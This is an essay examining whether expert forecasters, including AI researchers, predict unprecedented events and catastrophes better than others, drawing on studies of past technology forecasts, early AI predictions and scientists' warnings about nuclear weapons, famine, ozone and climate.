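*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), an influential paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, offers an explanation of why some experts forecast much better than others. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn what the signs mean.

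Weather forecasting meets both conditions. The atmosphere follows stable physical laws, and similar patterns of pressure and cloud recur. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day finds out within a day or so whether it rained, and gets more than 3,600 results in ten years. With that many results, the forecaster can discover, for example, that it rains on only half the days when they say 70%.

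Politics is less regular, and the feedback is easier to explain away. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) describes political advisers on the left and right who made bizarre excuses for their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Many had been wrong in opposite directions, but few seem to have learned much from their mistakes.

The arrival of AI systems more capable than people would meet neither condition. Nobody can have practised forecasting it, because it has no precedent, and signs that helped people forecast earlier technologies may not help with this one. Feedback on a forecast of extinction would come too late to improve anyone's judgement. These limits apply equally to LeCun's intuition that the danger is negligible and to Hinton's that it is large.

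Many AI researchers get prompt feedback on narrow questions. Someone who trains models may predict how well the next one will do on a test and learn the answer within weeks. Their knowledge should therefore be more useful for forecasting next year's systems than for forecasting whether people will keep control of much later ones. Arb thought, with only 40% confidence, that expertise could bring significant gains in complex fields such as machine learning.

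Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but experts can sometimes forecast an unfamiliar event by explicit calculation. Edmond Halley correctly predicted that a comet would return around the end of 1758, although nobody had successfully predicted a comet's return before. He could do this because Newton's laws had already worked for the planets. Someone who forecasts AI catastrophe, or rules it out, has no equally reliable theory to calculate from, so the lack of practice matters more.

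### How much knowledge is enough?

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (1980) that expertise beyond a minimal level adds little to the accuracy of forecasts of change. He advised people who need a forecast to hire a cheap expert instead of the best one.

Tetlock's results fit well with the claim that knowledge improves forecasts only up to a moderate level. Specialists and dilettantes were about equally accurate, and both were far better than undergraduates. The claim also fits the finding that social scientists benefited only a tiny amount from having published on a topic.

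Other evidence suggests that the threshold isn't always so low. Even among the Good Judgment Project's well-educated volunteers, those who knew more about politics forecast somewhat better. The COVID-19 experts clearly beat numerate lay people on three of four questions. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), researchers predicted experimental results with a median squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.28 for a group recruited at the University of Auckland.

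The last two comparisons are weaker objections than they look, because they compare experts with outsiders. Armstrong could accept that experts beat outsiders and still deny that a leading epidemiologist forecasts better than an ordinary one. His claim is probably too strong for fields with good feedback, where extra experience can keep improving judgement. It has held up fairly well in politics and social change. To test it for AI, researchers would need to ask eminent machine-learning scientists, ordinary ones and well-read outsiders the same short-range questions, and see whether the eminent scientists scored better than the ordinary ones.

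## Experts' record on long-range technology forecasts

Premise 3 of the argument from expertise is that able people keep their advantage when they forecast distant events without precedent. One way to test this is to score old technology forecasts whose dates have passed. In several of the best-known collections, a third to a half of the forecasts came true. But hardly any of the scorers compared experts with anyone else, so the collections are better evidence of how hard long-range forecasting is than of who does it well.

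### The RAND Delphi study and *The Year 2000*

In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, asked panels of experts when they expected various breakthroughs over the following decades. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop the most senior or eloquent person from dominating. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) presented the results, and governments and companies in many countries copied the method.

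Nobody seems to have published an overall hit rate for the RAND study, and many forecasts from that time are too vague to score. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied long-range forecasting for the funder Open Phil, gives examples from 1964 in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). One forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether that came true depends on how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Another was that a central data store "with wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

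Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes a follow-up to a different Delphi forecast, made in 1969. Researchers asked the original contributors to review their predictions, which turned out to have been over-optimistic. Many of the contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which included a famous list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND before co-founding a research institute. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with scientific and industrial experience mark each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average mark of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The judges gave some of their best marks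 to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to happen, or only that they thought most had a good chance. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, favours the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener offered even-money bets on those, "give or take a factor of five", which implies probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have thought the first 100 were even more likely.

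If they had put 90% on each of the hundred forecasts, their average Brier score would have been 0.90, compared with 0.50 for someone who said 50% every time. Even untrained people do better on general-knowledge questions, where they tend to be right 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, whereas Albright found that no other field did better than 50%. The same two people wrote every forecast, so the difference can't be due to their ability. Albright attributes it to sustained trends in computing. There was no such trend to extrapolate for human hibernation, whereas computer components became steadily cheaper and more powerful. This made new uses affordable, and those uses funded further improvement.

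Mullins (2012) and Fye and colleagues (2013) gathered many forecasts from published documents and checked whether and when each event had happened. As in earlier collections, forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. Short-range forecasts were also more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts obtained by consulting experts were the most likely to come true eventually, but quantitative methods such as extending a trend were better at predicting the date. If that result is sound, experts deserve more weight on whether a technology will arrive than on when. Muehlhauser was impressed by how openly the researchers had documented their work and paid for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, but he found the results hard to learn from and wasn't convinced by the random forecasts used for comparison.

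### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky commissioned Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions. Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make the 21st century the most important in history, so he had some interest in finding that long-range forecasts can work.

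Arb searched about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and none of their fiction, for predictions involving technology. Most of these had no target date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of that author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions with horizons of at least 30 years.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate, leaving out ambiguous | Hit rate, counting ambiguous as wrong |
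|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people believed at the time. On the hardest predictions, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 and 10, and Heinlein 1 and 16. In 1964 Asimov foresaw that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive and Heinlein's was bad, and concluded that the three had done about as well as one might expect of thoughtful people who weren't trying very hard.

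*Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, by the blogger Dan Luu, gives a much less favorable assessment of professional futurists. Luu took eight people from Wikipedia's list of futurists and found that only three had made enough precise predictions to calculate a meaningful accuracy rate. The business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

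Kaku's result is the most relevant to credentials. He wrote in 1997 that physicists had been particularly successful at predicting the broad outlines of the future, and he had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book. He had an elite technical training and access to many other people's expertise, and the predictions Luu marked were still nearly all wrong. (Luu read only about half the book.)

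Karnofsky and Luu reached different verdicts partly because they looked at different people. They also seem to have had different standards. Kurzweil's record shows how much this can matter, because several people have marked his predictions:

- Kurzweil claims to have been right 86% of the time, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct".
- A 2013 project found that his 1999 predictions about 2009 were true about as often as they were false.
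- A follow-up in 2020 found that false predictions about 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.
- Luu marked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, which an article had cited in support of the 86% figure, and got 7%.

Some of this variation comes from which predictions were marked, and Kurzweil predictably did worse over 20 years than over ten. But a gap between 86% and 7% must also reflect how generous the markers were. Arb's marks are open to dispute too. Karnofsky disagreed with some of them, and one of the first replies to his LessWrong post about the results said there was a lot of room for debate.

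Luu also tried to work out what good forecasters do differently. The futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, and they rarely examined their past mistakes. This resembles Tetlock's description of hedgehogs. The more accurate forecasters, such as Bill Gates and the engineer Steve Yegge, knew their subjects deeply. This contrast does little to support premise 3, because Luu chose the two groups differently. The futurists came from a Wikipedia list, but nobody on it had a good record, so Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory. People who knew their subjects just as well but were wrong are less likely to come to mind.

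### What the hit rates leave out

Muehlhauser concluded that it's difficult to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts, partly because of their vague wording. Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Few had much incentive to be accurate, since nobody planned to check their forecasts. Even for the most prominent studies he looked at, the people who ran or funded them apparently never checked the forecasts.

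The most serious problem is the lack of a baseline, meaning the score that a simple method or an ordinary person would have got on the same questions. For example, a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was only 3% too high, since the actual figure was about 370. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so a prediction of no change would have been only 12% too low, which makes the forecast less impressive than it first looks. A forecaster can also get a perfect score by choosing easy questions. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mainly because he made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made rash ones.

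Karnofsky accepts most of this but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He thinks past forecasters were often overconfident, but that overconfident forecasts can still be useful. People often seem to get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, and he finds that good enough to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. He also expects those forecasts to be better than the science-fiction writers', because people have spent thousands of hours on some of them and stated their uncertainty as probabilities.

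He is probably right that the record doesn't justify ignoring long-range forecasts. If even a third of an author's surprising predictions come true, a warning from that author deserves attention. But the hit rate for a whole list doesn't give the probability of any one item on it, especially when accuracy varies as much by subject as it did in *The Year 2000*. Hit rates also leave out important developments the forecaster failed to mention. And the extra effort he describes would help only if long-range accuracy depends on effort, which none of these collections tested.

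Neither reading does much to support premise 3, which would need evidence that experts beat less expert people on the same long-range questions. Karnofsky cites two more studies, with overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but he had read only their abstracts. He also says that such figures mean little without a sense of how hard the predictions were.

### Tetlock's 25-year forecasts

One small study makes the comparison. During the research for *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked 13 of the participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. He couldn't score the last answers until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

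The forecasters gave the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change, through secession, war or negotiation. Specialists had worked professionally on the subject being forecast, and the rest were highly educated generalists. Fifteen forecasters were specialists in nuclear proliferation across the two years, and nine were specialists in border disputes.

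The table gives average Brier scores, doubled from the published figures to fit a 0-to-2 scale. The last column shows the score someone would have got by assigning every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
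| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than generalists even 25 years ahead. At that range, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists also raised fewer false alarms, which counts against the suspicion that they exaggerate the danger they study. When they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

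Specialists in border disputes had no advantage at any range. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the subjects. Building a bomb requires engineering that experts understand well, and a weapons programme leaves signs years in advance, but political science has no equally reliable account of when a country will break up. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

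This is the best evidence for premise 3, but there isn't much of it. Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the specialists' advantage in predicting events that did happen rests on those three. Forecasts for the same country at 5, 10 and 25 years are also closely related, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to round every probability to the nearest 10%, which turned 65% of their answers into zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and say they deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well.

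The study also tested whether people's long-range forecasts were consistent with their short-range ones. If the chance of an event in each period is f and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Someone who gives a country a 20% chance of going nuclear in the next five years should give it about a 67% chance over 25 years, unless they expect the risk to change. Most people whose five-year forecast was at least 10% raised it too little for the 25-year period. The proliferation specialists came closest to the calculated figure. Anyone can check a forecast of AI catastrophe the same way, by asking whether the forecaster's five-year and 25-year figures are consistent.

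The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war. Proliferation specialists put it at 11% over 25 years, and generalists put it at 18%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better, but a single war would have reversed that result. The two groups' 100-year forecasts were almost the same, at 40% and 42%.

The specialists' success is more relevant to AI if AI's arrival resembles the spread of nuclear weapons than if it resembles the break-up of a country. Like nuclear weapons, AI relies on engineering, and experts can follow trends in computing power. But Pakistan was trying to build something that other countries already had, whereas nobody has yet built an AI system that outperforms every human.

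### Early promises about AI

Experts have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would store around a billion bits and could imitate a person well enough to fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. Ordinary home computers had that much memory by 2000, but convincing imitation took about two decades longer. As with Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, a steady trend in hardware was easier to predict than what people would be able to do with it.

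Herbert Simon, who later won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, predicted with Allen Newell in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, and the theorem arguably took more than sixty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. I. J. Good, more cautiously, thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the 20th century.

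Simon's and Minsky's forecasts are famous because they were so wrong, and they weren't typical of the field. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Their answers were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The first group was clearly too optimistic, but the other two look reasonable today. The most eminent experts may just have been the most excited, and judging the whole field by their forecasts would make it look worse than it was.

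In a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They reported that over a third of all predictors put its arrival roughly 15 to 25 years in the future, and that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from the non-experts'. Many writers have cited this similarity as proof that AI experts know no more than anyone else about when human-level AI will arrive.

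That result was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, and they agreed that they had made an error. AI Impacts then sorted the predictors by occupation. Researchers who worked specifically on human-level AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, and people outside AI and futurism expected it later. Those working on human-level AI may have expected it sooner because they knew the subject better, or because people who already expected it soon were more likely to work on it.

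More recent forecasts may eventually show which group was closer. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. Neither deadline has passed, and both forecasts look much less eccentric than they did when they were made. If human-level AI arrives close to 2029, Kurzweil will have been nearly right about the most important question despite being a poor forecaster in general. For now, the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration, as RAND researchers note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

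### The sceptics' record

Sceptics also made forecasts, and their record is better over short periods than over long ones.

| Sceptic | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| David Levy, chess master, 1968 | No computer will beat him in a match within ten years | Right: he won his bet in 1978 |
| Hubert Dreyfus, philosopher, 1972 | Translation that depends on understanding the context is beyond digital computers | Wrong by the 2020s |
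| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist, 1979 | Any program that can beat everyone at chess will have general intelligence | Wrong in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion |
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist, 1997 | It may take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go | Wrong in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |

Dreyfus had no technical standing in AI, and many researchers treated him with contempt. In 1965 he wrote a paper for RAND arguing that early successes would not lead to general intelligence, because people rely on skills and a sense of context that programmers can't write down as rules. For the next few decades he was a better guide than Simon or Minsky, who had far stronger credentials in the field. But he also classed some tasks as completely intractable for digital computers, including translating ordinary language in context and recognising varied and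 distorted patterns. Computers now do both well, so that forecast was wrong. His reasoning is easier to defend, because he was attacking programs made of explicit rules, and today's systems learn from examples instead.

Eminent scientists have made similar mistakes about other technologies. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine", and the first nuclear reactor started up nine years later. Clarke even proposed a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, the scientist is very probably wrong. But people remember these denials, like Simon's promises, because they were wrong, and they rarely write about scientists who correctly said that something wouldn't work. Many of Clarke's own correct predictions were that progress would be fairly unexciting,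 and several of Heinlein's were that things such as time travel wouldn't happen.

Albright's marks allow a fairer test. A sceptic who gave each of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations a 10% chance would have had an average Brier score of 0.74, better than the 0.90 Kahn and Wiener would have had if they had given each one 90%. On computers and communication, however, the sceptic would have done much worse, scoring about 1.30 against Kahn and Wiener's 0.34.

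Denials with short deadlines are also easy to get right. Someone who said every January from 1958 that no computer would beat the world chess champion that year would have been right 39 times before being wrong in 1997. That record would be excellent by most standards, but it would have given no warning of the champion's defeat. Similarly, Levy won his bet in 1978 but lost a match to a computer 11 years later.

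## Scientists' past warnings of catastrophe

Forecasts about phones and chess computers are only loosely comparable to a warning that AI could kill everyone. Eminent scientists have also predicted or denied disasters, and several of their claims are now old enough to check. The warnings that held up best came from people who had measured the danger and worked out how it would arise. But Ernest Rutherford, who had good measurements of atomic energy and understood them as well as anyone, still wrongly dismissed it as a practical source of power.

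### Snow on nuclear weapons

C. P. Snow warned in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960, that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called this a certainty. Snow had studied chemistry and physics and had managed technical staffing for the British government during the Second World War, but he was best known as a novelist.

No nuclear weapon has gone off by accident or in war since he spoke, but his warning applied only if the nuclear powers reached no agreement on testing, a condition that people who quote him tend to leave out. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all tests except those underground. Whether this partial ban met his condition is debatable, since the arms race carried on. He also predicted that China and several other states would have bombs within six years. China tested its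 first in 1964, but no other new country had tested one by the end of 1966.

Snow's certainty was unjustified even if his condition held. He argued from the laws of chance that if enough countries make enough weapons, some will explode through accident, folly or madness. That may be true eventually, but it doesn't follow that an explosion was certain within ten years. For the chance to reach 99% in that time, the risk would have to be about 37% a year. At 1% a year, the chance over ten years is about 10%, and it would take more than 450 years to reach 99%. Snow gave no reason to think the yearly risk was closer to 37% than to 1%.

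### Ehrlich on famine

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) says he was wrong from the moment he began writing. Famines killed a few million people that decade, in countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Ehrlich also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, but the rate fell. He also gave at least one probability, saying he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000.

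Ehrlich had excellent credentials, but they were in the study of butterflies. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (Dorling, 2026) describes his most important work as a 1964 paper on how butterflies and plants influence each other's evolution. In 2023 Ehrlich answered his critics by saying that his work had been peer-reviewed. Reviewers can judge whether an argument is reasonable, but they can't check a forecast before its date arrives. His main mistake was about farming. New varieties of wheat were already raising harvests in India and Pakistan when his book came out.

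### The bet with Julian Simon

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they put $200 on each. After ten years, the loser would pay the winner the change in the inflation-adjusted price of the whole basket. All five metals got cheaper, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon may have been lucky with the dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the time. In response, HumanProgress' *Luck or insight?* used a longer series that compared metal prices with workers' wages. It also reported results excluding years when the United States was at war, because the original contract would have been void if the country had been at war when the bet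 ended.

| Analysis | Number of bets | Measure of price | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 98 | Adjusted for inflation | 38.8% |
| HumanProgress | 110 | Relative to wages | 54.2% |
| HumanProgress, without war years | 73 | Relative to wages | 69.9% |

These percentages look more precise than they are. A bet starting in 1900 and one starting in 1901 share nine of their ten years, so Kiel and colleagues had the equivalent of only about ten separate bets. Measuring prices against wages also changes the question, because rising wages make metals more affordable even if the metals are as scarce as before. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won roughly half the decades, but concludes that Simon was right about the long run. Real prices of the five metals have hardly changed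 since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel.

The bet is therefore weak evidence about either man's judgement. It is even weaker evidence about famine, because it was on the prices of metals rather than food. Ehrlich could have won with a different start date, but his forecast of mass starvation would have been no more accurate.

After Ehrlich lost, he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second set of bets, mostly on environmental conditions. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare. Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead on their indicators over the following decade, but an analysis quoted in *Truth Serum* found that Simon would have won on all of his indicators except skin cancer. Life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004. People who warn of catastrophe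 can be right that conditions are getting worse but wrong about how this will affect people.

### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to score. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at MIT built a computer model that linked population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. In its standard run, growth continued into the early 21st century, then resource shortages reduced industrial and food production, and population fell. The team gave no probability for this outcome and said it wasn't an exact prediction.

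*The Limits to Growth* included a table in which the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992 if consumption kept growing exponentially and nobody found any more. Critics often cite these dates as the book's predictions, but the next column allowed for five times the known reserves, which moved the dates to 2001 and 2022. Neither gold nor oil has run out, so even the later dates were too pessimistic as forecasts.

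Later researchers have judged the model more favorably. In 2008 Graham Turner compared it with 30 years of data and found a good match with the standard run. Gaya Herrington (2021) compared newer data with four of the model's scenarios. The data most closely matched the scenario with twice the original resources, which ends in collapse, and the one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline.

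This is less impressive than it sounds, because the scenarios hardly differ before about 2020. Up to then they mostly show growth, which anyone extending existing trends would also have predicted. The book's warning is about the downturn, and Herrington's two closest scenarios both put the end of growth within roughly the next two decades, so the forecast of collapse is still unresolved.

### Rees and Pinker on a biological disaster

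In 2002 the astrophysicist Martin Rees offered a public bet that a single biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties within six months, with those six months beginning by the end of 2020. Steven Pinker took the bet. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article the two wrote together, Rees (2021) calls himself a non-expert but says that some better-informed colleagues thought such a catastrophe even more likely than he did.

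Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist, accepted Rees's bet for $400 in 2017. He argued that any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely, and that very few people both want to cause mass death and have the skill to engineer a virus. Rees replied that one success would be too many if the damage spread worldwide.

COVID-19 caused well over a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. The two men postponed the decision, then agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two of 11 named health agencies declared a laboratory origin more likely than not by the end of 2024. In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation, checked the list and found that none had.

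That rule measured what officials were willing to announce. Pinker told Ridley that he expected to win but put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%. Tamay posed almost the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*, and the forecasters' combined estimate was 3%. These estimates are compatible because an agency can stay silent even if a leak occurred.

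Experts haven't settled the origin of COVID-19 either. In a survey discussed in *Most experts believe COVID-19 was probably not a lab leak*, experts gave natural origin an average probability of 77%, although critics complained that the sample included few biosafety specialists. An advisory group convened by the WHO (2025) concluded that the available evidence favours an animal source, but China had withheld much of the information the group requested. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's members repeated that no one can be certain without more data.

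Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, instead puts the odds of a leak at 14,900 to 1. He multiplies four ratios, 2.3, 20, 27 and 12, each of which compares how well the two explanations account for one piece of evidence. If each ratio were five times too high, correcting them would lower the odds to about 24 to 1. Rees's bet can't be counted as a clear success or failure until this dispute is resolved, and it may never be.

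### Ozone and global warming

In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly break down near the ground, so they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of the reaction unchanged. Chemists had already measured the main reactions in the laboratory, and James Lovelock had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic.

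The size of the damage was much harder to predict than its cause. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual ozone loss of about 7% in 1976, 16% in 1979 and only 2–4% in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this hole, because scientists had not realised that icy clouds over the pole speed up the reactions. Measurements from research flights in 1987 showed that ozone was lowest where chlorine compounds were most abundant. Rowland and Molina had been right about the mechanism and direction of the change, and they shared a Nobel Prize in 1995.

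Climate scientists have the best-scored record of any group that has given such warnings. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed, and ten were consistent with them. The projections also relied on guesses about future emissions, which depend more on economics and politics than on physics. Once the researchers corrected for those guesses, 14 were consistent. The projections scored 0.69 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no warming.

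One of the less accurate projections was the middle scenario that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988, which overestimated the warming by about half. Much of the error came from assuming more methane and CFCs than there turned out to be, and governments had begun restricting CFCs because of the ozone warning. Hausfather and colleagues scored projections of average temperature and didn't test claims that warming would kill large numbers of people or bring down a civilisation. Testing those claims requires separate evidence about farming, migration and politics.

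### Rutherford and Szilard

Rutherford based his 1933 "moonshine" speech on his own laboratory's measurements of protons fired at atoms. So few hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and wondered whether neutrons would do better. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would keep growing on its own. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he saw it could lead to a bomb. But he had no experiments to support it and didn't know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin didn't discover until December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split.

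Enrico Fermi, a leading experimenter on neutrons, was still doubtful about a nuclear chain reaction in 1939. As Szilard later told the story, Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when pressed, said he meant 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if we may die of it. Fermi built the first reactor three years later.

### A pattern with exceptions

The table shows how much each claim relied on a tested mechanism, on measurements and on knowledge from the forecaster's own field. Some of the entries are debatable.

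| Claim | Tested mechanism | Measurements | Own field | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow: bombs going off by 1970 | No | No | No | Didn't happen |
| Ehrlich: mass famine in the 1970s | No | Partly | No | Didn't happen |
| *The Limits to Growth*: collapse | No | Partly | Partly | Unresolved |
| Rees: biological disaster by 2020 | Partly | No | No | Disputed |
| Rowland and Molina: ozone loss | Yes | Yes | Partly | Happened |
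| Climate scientists: warming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Happened |
| Szilard: nuclear chain reaction | No | No | Partly | Happened |
| Rutherford: no atomic power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrong |

Apart from the last two rows, the table fits the pattern almost perfectly. Working in one's own field seems the least important of the three, since Rowland was a radiochemist who had only recently begun studying the atmosphere. His knowledge of chemistry was still relevant, though, while Ehrlich's knowledge of butterflies didn't help him predict wheat harvests.

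Rutherford's measurements were sound, but they covered only one way of releasing atomic energy. A well-founded denial of a danger is harder to produce than a well-founded warning, because the denier has to rule out every route to disaster, while the person warning needs to find only one that works. This doesn't make warnings more likely to be true, since something else can prevent a disaster that looks possible, as plant breeders did with the famines Ehrlich predicted.

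Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and he and two colleagues later correctly ruled it out. They calculated that even if nitrogen nuclei reacted as readily as possible, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. But in 1954 the laboratory tested a hydrogen bomb that it expected to yield about 6 megatons, and the yield was 15. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Los Alamos could draw on tested theory, measurements and the right specialists both times, but the bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

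### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

A warning can fail to come true because people acted on it. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict CFCs, and the worst ozone losses never happened. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without those restrictions, and it lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. Anyone who judged Rowland and Molina, who had warned about CFCs, only by today's ozone layer would think they had exaggerated.

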